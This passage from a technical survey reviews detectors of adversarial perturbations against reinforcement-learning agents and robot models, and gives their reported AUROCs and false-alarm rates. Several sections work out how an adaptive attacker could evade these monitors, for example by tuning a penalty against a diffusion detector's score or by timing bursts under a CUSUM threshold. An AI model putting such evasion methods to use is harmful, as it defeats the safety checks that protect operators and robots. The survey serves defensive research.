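An adaptive attacker could also deliberately alter the prediction. Lin and colleagues did not test this, but gave two reasons to expect it to be difficult. The attacker must begin at least m steps before the decision that matters, because the agent has already stored the earlier frames, and they expected the extra altered frames to make the attack easier to spot. But the detector's score depends only on the policy's actions. If the early perturbations affect the predictor and leave the actions unchanged, the extra frames need not trigger the detector.

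Their other reason is that they knew of no frame predictor whose output could be an adversarial example for another network. An attacker with the weights of both networks could search for such an output directly. The attacker would choose perturbations of at most ε for the last m + 1 frames to solve:

minimise Q(s_t, a_t), where a_t is the action the policy takes on õ_t, subject to D(π(ô_t), π(õ_t)) ≤ H

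Here ô_t depends on the altered history. Both networks are differentiable, so the attacker can use PGD with a penalty for exceeding H.

Recent work on robots suggests that such an attacker could easily disturb the prediction but might struggle to control it. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) attacked LingBot-VA, a model that predicts a short future from camera images and uses it to choose a robot's actions. They measured the damage as one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked predictions, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack scored 0.135 and random noise scored 0.002.

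An attack meant to make the model predict a particular different scene closed only about 21% of the gap, and the decoded video still showed the original scene.

Spoiling the predicted frame is more likely to trigger an alarm in visual foresight than to hide an attack, because it tends to make the two action distributions disagree. To evade detection, the attacker must make the policy choose the same wrong action on both the current and predicted frames. The difficulty of controlling predictions favours the defender, but producing any prediction that leads to that action may be much easier than producing a particular scene. An attacker could also overwhelm an operator with false alarms by spoiling predictions while leaving the current frame clean.

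### Detectors built on world models

Many newer agents already include a predictor called a world model, a dynamics model that the agent learns from experience and can use to practise in simulation. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces the use of prediction error for detecting environment changes back to 2006. Current world models make this practical for images, and recent detectors use them to look for many kinds of unexpected input.

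Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, a paper presented at a conference in 2025, built a detector on DreamerV2. This agent keeps a running summary h of the past and describes the current situation with a short code z. The detector compares four estimates of the probabilities of z:

- q uses both the history and the current frame.
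- p_h uses only the history.
- p_o uses only the frame.
- p_0 uses neither.

It raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

KL(q ‖ p_h) ≤ KL(q ‖ p_0) − KL(q ‖ p_o)

The left side, often called surprise, measures how much the frame changes the estimate made from the history. The right side measures how much closer an estimate from the frame alone is to the full estimate, which uses both the history and the frame, than an uninformed guess is. In normal play the terms might be 2 ≤ 10 − 3, which holds, so there is no alarm. If the game changes and the terms become 9, 10 and 6, the left side (9) exceeds the right side (4), and the detector raises an alarm. The right side is recomputed at each step and serves as the threshold, so nobody has to tune one.

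This detector had a false positive rate of at most about 1% in every Atari and simulated control environment tested. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 when the cars in Freeway became invisible, but 0.708 when a boxer in Boxing could use only one arm. For a simulated walker, the AUROC was 0.911 with strong noise and 0.573, close to chance, with weak noise. The weak-noise result gives little reason to expect the detector to work well on small, carefully computed perturbations, although random noise is not itself an attack.

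Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues also tested a version that decodes two predictions, one made with the current frame and one without it, into images and compares their pixels. This version was generally worse than the inequality at separating changed games from normal ones. With the enemies removed from Seaquest, for example, its AUROC was 0.678, compared with 0.962 for the inequality. They attribute this to pixel error being a poor measure of differences in meaning, which is also a reason to compare actions, as visual foresight does.

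Another of their tests shows why the predictor's training data matters. They trained an agent that always crossed a small maze from left to right, so it rarely saw the back of a door. When it started on the other side, the detector flagged the door as new, although the door had not changed. Training from both sides of the maze raised detection accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra et al., 2025) uses a similar approach to protect simulated cars from faulty sensors. For an agent with several sensors, the method looks for the combination of sensors that causes the least surprise and ignores the rest. For an agent with one camera, it rejects a frame when the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal. With the DreamerV3 agent, the reconstruction starts from an empty history, so the test is closer to the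 single-frame autoencoder than to visual foresight.

The experiments included noise, glare, blocked views, brightness changes and delayed frames. In those with several sensors, at least one sensor was always unaffected. An attacker who can alter every sensor would leave the agent with no clean sensor to use as a reference.

Two robot monitors predict what should happen during a planned movement. *PATCH* (2026) describes a system for two real robot arms. The system watches the region the movement will pass through and is meant to raise an alarm for lasting obstructions there, but not for brief ones or for irrelevant changes elsewhere. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's joint readings and recent actions to calculate where its gripper should appear in the camera image, then compares this with what the camera shows.

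The joint readings give ActFovea a reference that does not depend on earlier camera frames, so an attacker who controls only the camera cannot corrupt it the way a universal perturbation might corrupt a frame predictor. The system stopped the robot safely in every trial that replayed a single frozen frame. For visual disturbances, however, Yu and colleagues tested only fixed overlays, delays and frozen frames, not perturbations computed to mislead the robot's policy or evade the monitor.

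An altered frame can also affect predictions for longer in a recurrent world model than in visual foresight. Visual foresight uses a fixed window, so an altered frame leaves the predictor's input after m steps. A recurrent world model carries information forward in its summary h, where the effects of many small changes can build up. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that use such models, therefore describes their weakness as temporal rather than confined to single frames. A detector that relies on the same summary may be comparing new frames with predictions the attacker has already influenced.

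### Tests against computed attacks

Some robot models predict a future and choose actions together, so a simple safety check would be to stop the robot if the predicted future looks wrong. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, designed an attack to evade such a check. It searches for a perturbation that changes the actions as much as possible, with a penalty for changing the predicted future.

On one model, the attack lowered the success rate on simulated tasks from 98.1% to 63.0%, compared with 61.5% for a version without the penalty, so the model failed about as often when the attacker also tried to keep the prediction normal. However, random noise with the same budget alone lowered success to 71.0%. The penalty also reduced the average change in the predicted future by only about 7%, from 14.01 to 13.04, which would help only against a monitor whose threshold fell within that narrow range.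 Visual foresight differs from such a monitor because it compares the policy's actions on two frames instead of judging the predicted future alone.

Chen and colleagues tested a detector against computed attacks, including adaptive ones. LingBot-VA generates its predictions with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and repeatedly corrects it. The detector gives the finished prediction back to the model at low noise levels and measures how much the model corrects it. A natural-looking prediction should need only a small correction. In tests on eight tasks, the AUROC was 0.89 at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 1.00 at 0.2 and 0.4. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 62% of attacks at a budget of 0.1 and all of them at 0.2 and 0.4.

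They then gave the attacker access to the detector's score. The adaptive attacker maximised the damage to the prediction minus λ times the score, so a larger λ put more weight on avoiding detection. The results came from four tasks:

| λ | Damage to the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the attacker at λ = 2 kept more than half of the original damage while the AUROC fell to 0.31, which means that the detector usually scored altered predictions as more normal than clean ones. The remaining damage, 0.156, was still greater than random noise caused at any budget they tested, including 0.8. These results don't fully support their conclusion that the defence holds because the attacker can avoid detection only by giving up the damage. An alarm for unusually low scores might catch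 this attacker, but an attacker who chose λ between 0.5 and 2 could aim for scores close to those of clean predictions.

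## Prediction error in control tasks

When an agent observes a few joint positions and velocities instead of an image, a detector can compare the predicted and received readings directly, whereas visual foresight runs the policy on both. The main difficulty is deciding how large an error must be to suggest an attack.

### Scoring one prediction

The residual is the received observation minus the predicted one. Suppose an agent observes a cart's position and velocity ten times a second, and its action sets the cart's acceleration. The observed position is 2.00, the observed velocity is 1.00, and the action is 0.50. A simple dynamics model predicts a position of 2.00 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 2.10 and a velocity of 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 1.05. If the next observation is (2.14, 1.03), the residual is (0.04, −0.02).

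Whether this is large depends on the model's usual errors. Suppose that in clean runs these errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 for position and 0.05 for velocity. The position is then off by 4 standard deviations and the velocity by 0.4. Adding the squares gives a score of d² = 16.16.

If the clean errors are independent and Gaussian, the score for two readings exceeds d² with probability exp(−d²/2), which here is about 1 in 3,200. A threshold of 9.21 would give a false positive rate of 1%. If the errors were not scaled by their standard deviations, residuals of (0.04, −0.02) and (0.02, 0.04) would score the same because they have the same length. With scaling, the second has a d² of only 4.64, which about one clean step in ten would exceed.

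Some models also predict a standard deviation σ_i for each reading, which can change from state to state. The negative log-likelihood of the observation is then:

−log p(o_(t+1)|o_t, a_t) = ½ Σ_i r_i²/σ_i² + Σ_i log σ_i + constant

The first sum is d². The second sum is larger in states where the model predicts larger errors, so a fixed threshold on the whole expression flags clean observations more often in those states.

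Short observations also contain less evidence than images. If an attacker shifts each of n readings by ε, and the model's errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the attack raises d² by n(ε/σ)² on average, while d² normally varies by about √(2n). For HalfCheetah, with 17 readings and ε equal to half of σ, the increase is 4.25 and the normal variation is 5.8, so one step gives little evidence of an attack. For a frame of 7,056 pixels and the same ε/σ, the increase is about 15 times the normal variation. Real frame predictors do not have independent errors at each pixel, so the advantage of images is smaller than this.

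Detection also depends on how a perturbation changes over time. As in the earlier example of a robot on a line, a constant offset to the cart's position readings causes a prediction error only when it begins. Adding 0.05 to every velocity reading, however, makes the model overestimate each new position by 0.005. This error is half a standard deviation, too small to notice in one step, but it always has the same sign, so a rule that adds up evidence over time could detect it.

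### Why a large residual is ambiguous

A large residual may mean that an attacker altered a reading, but a broken sensor or a change in the physics can produce the same residual. If the cart appears 0.04 too far along the track, the reading may be false, or something may have pushed the cart. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call false readings sensory anomalies and changes in the environment's behaviour semantic anomalies.

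The transition may also be genuine but random. If a cart sometimes slips on its track, more training data will not let a model predict each slip. Many experiments avoid this problem. Chobanov (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that earlier work on prediction error had used environments without noise, where the same state and action always led to the same next state.

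Finally, the model may not have learned this kind of transition well. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the errors of learned models typically rise late in a sequence and near contacts, so this trend alone can trigger a detector's alarm. A walking robot touches the ground at every step. A single threshold high enough to tolerate the errors at those moments lets an attacker cause larger prediction errors without being detected while the foot is in the air.

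### An ensemble of dynamics models

Training several models helps with the last of these problems. Models trained on different samples of the same data usually make similar predictions for familiar transitions and different predictions for unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector based on this idea, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM).

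PEDM trains each network on its own set of transitions, drawn at random with replacement from the recorded ones (bootstrapping). *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) explains that each network takes the current observation and action and outputs a probability distribution over the next state. The detector then compares the predictions with the next observation. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the researchers behind PEDM, gives the score as the straight-line distance between the predicted and observed next state.

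A detector can combine the prediction errors of an ensemble in several ways, such as taking their average or their minimum. Suppose a ball can bounce to −1 or +1, and half of the sampled predictions fall near each. If the ball lands at +1, the average error is about 1, even though no one has altered the observation. The minimum error is close to 0, so a detector that uses the minimum tolerates this kind of randomness. But an attacker can then evade detection with an altered observation that is close to just one of the predictions.

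Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Reacher, where it moves a simulated arm to a target. The first two rows below cover changes to the agent's actions, its body mass or the forces acting on it. In the last two, the observations had noise of constant strength from the start, and partway through the episode the noise became correlated over time.

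| Change to be detected | AUROC, CartPole | AUROC, Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change to actions or physics | 0.59–0.82 | 0.59–0.74 |
| Severe change to actions or physics | 0.90–1.00 | 0.56–0.99 |
| Noise becomes correlated with the previous step | 0.55–0.60 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Noise becomes correlated with the step before that | 0.51–0.62 | 0.50–0.51 |

PEDM detected most severe changes well, but was usually close to chance on noise that was correlated over time. Nasvytis and colleagues had predicted this, because such noise may barely affect any single transition. They warn that ignoring this kind of noise could leave a system open to attacks that use similarly correlated perturbations. A perturbation that stays the same at every step is the extreme case of such correlation.

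A detector with a high AUROC may still raise alarms too late. Haider and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it, then made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the table's edge or made it slide. They counted dropping the box as an accident. They reran each episode, freezing the arm at earlier and earlier steps, to find the last moment at which stopping would have prevented the accident. On average, this was 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change.

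PEDM and a simple detector that measured each state's distance from states in the training data both had an average AUROC of 0.90 for detecting the changes. With thresholds that passed 99% of clean steps, PEDM gave a timely alarm before 65% of accidents and the simple detector before 52%. By the same standard, PEDM's false positive rate was 81%, which shows that harmless changes are hard to separate from dangerous ones.

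None of these tests used perturbations computed to mislead the policy. An optimised attack could be easier or much harder to detect than a slightly heavier box, so PEDM's results on changed physics do not show how well it would detect such an attack.

### A recurrent predictor

PEDM predicts from a single observation and action. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, had earlier built a detector that uses the whole history of observations. It trains a separate recurrent implicit quantile network for each reading, such as one joint angle. Each network keeps a running summary of the past and produces random samples of the reading's next value. With enough samples, the detector can estimate the distribution of that value without assuming it is Gaussian.

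To predict further ahead, the detector feeds each sampled observation back into the networks and samples the next one. Five models with eight samples each give 40 predictions for a given time. The score is their average L1 distance from the received observation. Danesh and Fern then used a cumulative rule to turn the scores into alarms.

The horizon Δ is the number of steps ahead that the model predicts. A longer horizon makes the residual from slow drift larger, but it also makes predictions less accurate. If a faulty sensor drifts by 0.001 per step, a one-step prediction starts from a reading that has already drifted, so the new reading is only another 0.001 off. A 20-step prediction starts from a reading taken 20 steps earlier, so the difference is 0.020. A constant offset added by an attacker affects the residual for Δ steps after it begins, instead of just one. In Danesh and Fern's tests,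 longer horizons helped with slow drift but made it harder to detect a sensor that suddenly dropped to zero.

The tests covered seven control tasks, with four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the physics. Danesh and Fern left out changes that made the agent fail almost at once, since those are trivial to detect. Averaged over the recurrent networks and three simpler predictors, the AUROC with a one-step horizon ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, and from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed physics. On Acrobot, a swinging arm with two links, removing the recurrent memory lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78.

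The results for sensor faults are limited evidence about detecting attacks, because some of the faults were very large. On Acrobot, the random noise had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Four of Acrobot's six readings are sines and cosines, which always lie between −1 and 1, so a simple range check would catch much of this noise. An attacker with a small perturbation budget would not produce readings so far out of range.

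The recurrent detector also raised alarms at 7% to 17% of normal time steps. Danesh and Fern say that practical use would require reducing false alarms by orders of magnitude. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, the 2023 PEDM paper found that PEDM was about as good as the recurrent detector on Danesh and Fern's tests and much better on new tests with changed physics.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

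High false alarm rates make a guarantee attractive. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) offers one based on conformal prediction, which sets thresholds without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution.

Their detector uses conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs). An ordinary variational autoencoder compresses its input into a probability distribution over short codes, then reconstructs the input from a sampled code. A CVAE also receives context. In this detector, the input is the new state s_2 and the context is the previous state s_1, so the network learns which states usually follow which. It does not need the action as a separate input, because the trained policy determines how the agent acts in s_1. The score is the mean squared error of the reconstruction.

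The detector works as follows:

1. Train N networks from different random starting weights on transitions from the normal environment. Prashant and colleagues used N = 5.
2. Record each network's error on M further clean transitions, and sort all M × N errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose δ between 0 and 1, and set the threshold at position δ × M × N in the sorted list. With δ = 0.95, about 95% of the recorded errors are smaller.
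4. For each new transition, compute N errors and raise an alarm only if all of them reach the threshold.

The last step is equivalent to using the minimum error as the score.

In the standard conformal argument for one network, the threshold is set at, for example, the 950th smallest of 999 clean errors. A new clean error from the same process is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Fifty of those places are above the threshold, so the false positive rate is 5%. With several networks, an alarm requires every network's error to be high, so false alarms cannot be more frequent than the networks' average rate of high errors. The false positive rate is therefore still at most about 5%.

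This argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Successive transitions from one episode generally are not exchangeable, but one random transition from each of many episodes would be. The 5% is also an average over all clean transitions, so a detector on a walking robot could raise almost all of its false alarms when the robot's feet hit the ground and still satisfy the guarantee.

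Prashant and colleagues describe their guarantee as a true positive rate of 1 − δ. To guarantee 95% detection, δ must be 0.05, which puts the threshold below about 95% of the prediction errors on clean transitions, so a single network would flag about 95% of those transitions. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed true positive rate brings a high false positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce the false positives.

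Even then, the guarantee holds only if abnormal transitions produce errors at least as large as clean ones, which clean data cannot establish. With a threshold of 0.4, an attack that produces errors of 0.5 always raises an alarm, and one that produces errors of 0.3 never does. Both attacks are compatible with the same calibration data, so that data can limit false alarms but not missed attacks. Requiring the networks to agree weakens the guarantee further. If each of five networks has a 95% chance of a high error, the chance that all five do is between 75% and 95%.

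An attacker may be able to keep the CVAE's error low on purpose because the CVAE, like the single-frame autoencoder tested on Atari games, receives the suspicious observation as its input and may reproduce the perturbation. PEDM avoids this problem because it predicts without using the new observation. Aljaafari and colleagues add that the CVAE method is sensitive to poor reconstructions and to a badly chosen model.

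Prashant and colleagues tested their detector on altered physics and random changes to the agent's actions, not on optimised perturbations of the agent's observations. Its average AUROC for these changes ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across four tasks, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. These figures do not show whether a particular threshold achieves the promised detection rate.

### Detecting and denoising optimised attacks

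Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, tested their detector against four well-studied observation attacks designed to harm the agent. They applied the attacks to trained agents in continuous control tasks. Some agents had deterministic policies, and others drew their actions at random from a learned distribution.

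The defence consists of a detector and a denoiser. When the detector flags an observation, the denoiser estimates the clean one for the policy to use.

The policy needs no retraining, and neither part of the defence needs data from an environment under attack. This is an advantage for physical robots, because methods such as Zhang and colleagues' alternating training repeatedly expose the agent to an attacker, which could make a real robot fall many times. A denoiser can learn from recorded clean runs with perturbations added afterwards. But such recordings contain few of the awkward positions a robot reaches after an attack has begun to work, so a denoiser trained only on them might be less accurate there.

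A detector can use a lower threshold, and so miss fewer attacks, if its alarms only trigger a denoiser. A false alarm then does little harm, provided the denoiser barely changes a clean observation. A false positive rate of 5% might be acceptable in that case, but it would be far too high if each alarm stopped the robot or called an operator.

Under the four attacks, the defended agents performed about as well as agents with state-of-the-art adversarial training. Success against known attacks does not guarantee success against new ones, or against an attacker who knows about the detector and chooses perturbations to avoid it.

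## Accumulating evidence over time

A detector that adds up its scores over many steps can find perturbations that are too small to notice in one, although the alarm comes later. In the earlier cart example, false velocity readings put the cart half a standard deviation behind its predicted position at every step. Suppose the model's other errors are independent and Gaussian, and the detector adds up the errors over n steps. The attack shifts the sum by 0.5n, while the sum's normal variation grows only as √n. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch these shares of attacks:

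| Steps added up | Shift caused by the attack | Normal variation of the sum | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 5 | 57% |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | over 99% |

The detector has to keep the sign of each error. Over 20 steps, this attack shifts a sum of signed errors by 2.2 times its normal variation, but a sum of absolute errors by only 0.7 times. Squared errors also lose the sign, as does the d² score from the cart example.

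The errors also have to be roughly independent. If the correlation between errors is 0.5 one step apart, 0.25 two steps apart and so on, the detector needs about three times as many steps for the same result.

### The CUSUM rule

Adding up a whole episode works badly when an attack starts late, because hundreds of clean steps add random variation and no evidence. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by starting again from zero whenever the evidence runs out. At each step it updates a running total:

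S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the score at step t, scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in clean play. The rule subtracts an allowance k at every step, so the total tends to fall when nothing is wrong. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level.

With k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, a steady score of 1 adds 0.5 to the total at each step and triggers an alarm after ten steps. If the score is 1 on every fourth step and 0 otherwise, the total rises to 0.5 and returns to 0 on the next step, so it never reaches the alarm level.

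If the scores are independent and Gaussian, these settings give a false alarm about once every 930 steps, or about once a minute at 15 decisions a second. They take 38 steps on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. Setting k to half the shift one wants to detect, here 0.25, and raising the alarm level to about 8.5 reduces the average detection time to about 31 steps with the same rate of false alarms.

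An attacker who knows the settings can work out how much they can alter without raising an alarm. With k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, the detector stays silent as long as the scores over every run of n steps add up to less than 5 + 0.5n. If each altered frame scores 2 and each clean one 0, the attacker can alter three frames in a row, leave the next nine clean so that the total falls back to zero, and repeat. The attacker can therefore alter a quarter of all frames, in short bursts like those that Kos and Song timed to do the most harm in Pong.

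Accumulating evidence is unnecessary when a single observation is enough to detect the attack. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues trained eleven standard outlier detectors on the internal activations of a network driving a simulated car. They tested each detector on one random step per episode. Against the largest PGD perturbations tested, the AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

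However, they set one detector's false positive rate to 10% and stopped the car at the first alarm. Episodes lasted up to 40 steps, and if false alarms were independent, more than 98% of clean drives of that length would end in a needless stop. Attacked cars crashed less often with the detector, but stopping cars at random would also prevent some crashes.

### Patterns in the agent's actions

Pintor and colleagues suggest adding the agent's recent actions to the detector's inputs. Tekgul and colleagues had already built the action-only detector mentioned earlier, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3). It relies on how often a trained agent follows one action with another, which is similar across clean episodes.

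AD3 works as follows:

1. Record 12 clean episodes and make a table of how often each action follows each other action.
2. Run 24 more clean episodes. After a starting period, compute the KL divergence between the current episode's table and the learned one at every step. Set the threshold at a high percentile of these values, or at the largest of them.
3. In use, update the current episode's table after every action. Raise an alarm if the divergence stays far enough above the threshold during a window of steps.

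Suppose a detector has learned that in clean play "up" is followed by "up" 70% of the time, "stay" 20% and "down" 10%. In another clean episode the shares might be 68%, 21% and 11%, a KL divergence of about 0.001 from the learned shares. If an attack changes them to 40%, 20% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.33. No single action in the attacked episode has to look odd, since the agent sometimes goes from "up" to "down" in clean play too.

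Tekgul and colleagues tested AD3 on three games, with three training algorithms and five attacks for each game. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.01 and included universal perturbations. Here precision and recall refer to whole episodes:

| Game | Setups with perfect precision and recall | Lowest precision | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15 of 15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 12 of 15 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
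| Breakout | 5 of 15 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The Pong result includes universal perturbations that had ruined the play of agents protected by visual foresight. A fixed pattern that evades visual foresight still changes what the agent does.

In the three Freeway setups where AD3 missed attacks, its recall was 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The attacks in these setups changed few of the agent's actions, as few as 20% to 30% in some episodes. In at least one setup, the agent's return also stayed high, so the attacks AD3 missed there did little damage.

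Detection is harder in Breakout than in Pong because an attacked agent soon loses. Some attacked episodes ended after 112 steps, so Tekgul and colleagues had to shorten the starting period from the 400 steps used in Pong to 60 and the window from 200 to 40. A table built from so few actions is unreliable.

Breakout has four actions, so the table contains 12 independent probabilities. By a standard approximation, chance alone produces a divergence of about 12/(2n) after n steps. That is 0.015 after 400 steps but 0.1 after 60, and a divergence of 0.1 is large enough to make clean episodes look attacked. For the DQN agent in Breakout, precision was 0.7 against four of the five attacks and 0.2 against the other.

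Each figure comes from ten episodes, and a detector that misses one attack in five would catch all ten about 11% of the time. Perfect detection in fifteen Pong setups is much stronger evidence than perfect detection in one. But Tekgul and colleagues chose AD3's settings for each game and agent by searching for the best combined precision and recall. This requires examples of attacked episodes, so an operator facing an unknown attack could not tune AD3 in the same way.

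AD3 is also slow. With the Pong settings, the starting period and the window together take 600 steps, or 40 seconds at 15 decisions a second. Stopping the game then can still prevent a defeat, but it cannot recover points lost before the alarm.

Detection is likely to take longer if the attack begins late, because the table covers the whole episode. After 1,000 clean steps and 100 attacked ones, for example, only one entry in eleven comes from the attack. A CUSUM rule applied to the same action pairs would not dilute the evidence in this way.

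Tekgul and colleagues designed AD3 to detect attacks that last throughout an episode. They acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by altering fewer frames, but say this makes the attack less effective. Kos and Song's results suggest that the attack may lose little effectiveness if the attacker picks the right frames.

### Features of recent readings

AD3 needs a short list of possible actions, which control tasks with continuous actions lack. Nasvytis and colleagues instead look for patterns in the observations with a detector called DEXTER. It takes the last ten values of each reading, such as one joint angle, and computes many features from them, including the median, the number of peaks, the correlation between successive values and the strength of different frequencies. Aljaafari and colleagues count 794 features per reading.

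DEXTER scores the features with an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the clean data at a random value of a random feature. An unusual point tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a shorter path gives a higher score. DEXTER trains one forest per reading and averages their scores. It needs neither a dynamics model nor examples of attacks.

A variant called DEXTER+C applies the CUSUM rule to these scores, using the average clean score as k. It sets the alarm level so that the highest total reached in an episode exceeds it in only 1% of clean episodes, which is the target false alarm rate.

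As printed, the algorithm resets the totals to zero when the detector is in use but never during calibration. Resetting can only raise a total, so the true false alarm rate could be above 1%.

DEEDEE, which Aljaafari and colleagues published in October 2025, replaces the 794 features with two. One is the mean of the last ten values. The other is a kernel similarity, which measures how close the latest value is to the nine before it:

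similarity = 1.5 · exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of the nine squared differences

The constant σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the differences grow. The rest of the method is the same as in DEXTER. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM (the ensemble of dynamics models) and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

Both detectors were much better than PEDM at most of the correlated-noise tests described earlier. The ranges below cover three noise levels for the first four rows and five kinds of fault for the last:

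| Change to be detected | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, noise correlated with the previous step | 0.55–0.60 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.90–0.96 |
| CartPole, noise correlated with the step before that | 0.51–0.62 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.84–0.89 |
| Reacher, noise correlated with the previous step | 0.81–0.87 | 0.67–0.97 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Reacher, noise correlated with the step before that | 0.50–0.51 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.77–0.80 |
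| Reacher, severe change to actions or physics | 0.56–0.99 | 0.62–0.73 | 0.65–0.72 |

PEDM usually performed much better on severe faults, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 for four of the five. A sudden large fault shows up in a single transition, whereas a ten-step window still contains mostly normal values when the fault begins. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore suggest running both kinds of detector.

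Accumulating a score over time does not help if the score carries no information. Nasvytis and colleagues also added a CUSUM rule to PEDM, but on CartPole with correlated noise it still took 79 to 199 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 13 to 23 for DEXTER+C. On severe CartPole faults, PEDM was faster, needing 1 to 3 steps while DEXTER+C needed at least 50.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither of its features measures correlation directly. Simple arithmetic suggests that both features respond to it indirectly. If noise of constant strength changes from uncorrelated to a correlation of 0.95 between successive steps, its ten-step mean varies almost three times as widely, and the average squared difference between the latest value and the nine before it falls by more than three quarters.

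The same reasoning suggests that DEXTER and DEEDEE would miss many small perturbations, because they compare a window with all normal windows and do not predict what that window should contain. For example, a constant offset of 0.05 in a cart's position moves the mean by 0.05, which is far less than the true position varies in normal play. Aljaafari and colleagues leave tests on deliberately constructed anomalies to future work.

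### Comparing scores at the same step

Nasvytis et al. and Aljaafari et al. calculated these AUROC figures by comparing scores after a change with scores before it in the same episodes. This can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a useless detector outputs the step number as its score. If the change happens at step 167, every later score is higher than every earlier one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.

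The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) corrects for this with matched-time evaluation. It runs each test episode twice from the same random seed, once with the anomaly and once without. It then compares the detector's scores at the same step of both runs, such as step 300. The step-number detector gives both the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

The benchmark tests eight detectors on nine anomalies in LunarLander, using one trained DQN and 20 episodes per anomaly. Each episode has up to 500 steps, and the anomaly begins a third of the way through. Five anomalies alter the recorded observations, for example by adding noise, setting readings to zero or delaying them. The other four change the actions or the physics during the run.

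Correcting for time changed the results most for a detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar stretches of play drift apart. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps before and after the change, but 0.539 when they matched times. Even on clean episodes, it separated early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM's average fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, which was still the best with matched times. A detector based on time-series features came second with 0.839.

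CUSUM came last, at 0.495. According to a later description of this baseline, it accumulates how far each reading lies from its average in clean play. This may explain the low score, because a lander starts high and ends on the ground, so its altitude can stay on one side of the average for long stretches of a normal flight, and deviations can build up without an attack. Applying CUSUM to prediction errors instead would avoid this problem.

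The hardest anomalies to detect were observation delay, where the best detector had an AUROC of 0.697, and a change in the physics that applied only when the lander fired its main engine, where the best had 0.636. For random noise, the best AUROC was 0.999.

Despite its good ranking, PEDM was slow to raise alarms. Its average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334, compared with 49 for the time-series features. Mittag and colleagues had set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in a set of clean transitions, and many altered steps scored higher than their clean counterparts but stayed below that threshold.

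Matched-time evaluation can be used to test detectors but not to monitor a deployed agent, which has no matching clean run for comparison. When a fault changes the agent's path, the comparison also includes the later effects of that change. A detector can then score well by responding to the lander's unusual position rather than to the fault that caused it.

### Testing which parts of a detector help

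The same researchers extended the benchmark in November 2026, in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. The paper's method, ACTI, is designed to correct for the hard-to-predict transitions described earlier, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground.

ACTI trains two networks on clean transitions. The forward model predicts the change from o_t to o_(t+1), given o_t and the action a_t. The reverse model predicts the change back from o_(t+1) to o_t, given o_(t+1) and the same action. Each model's errors give a likelihood, q_f for the forward model and q_r for the reverse one. ACTI first takes the difference between their logarithms:

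i_t = log q_f(o_(t+1)|o_t, a_t) − log q_r(o_t|o_(t+1), a_t)

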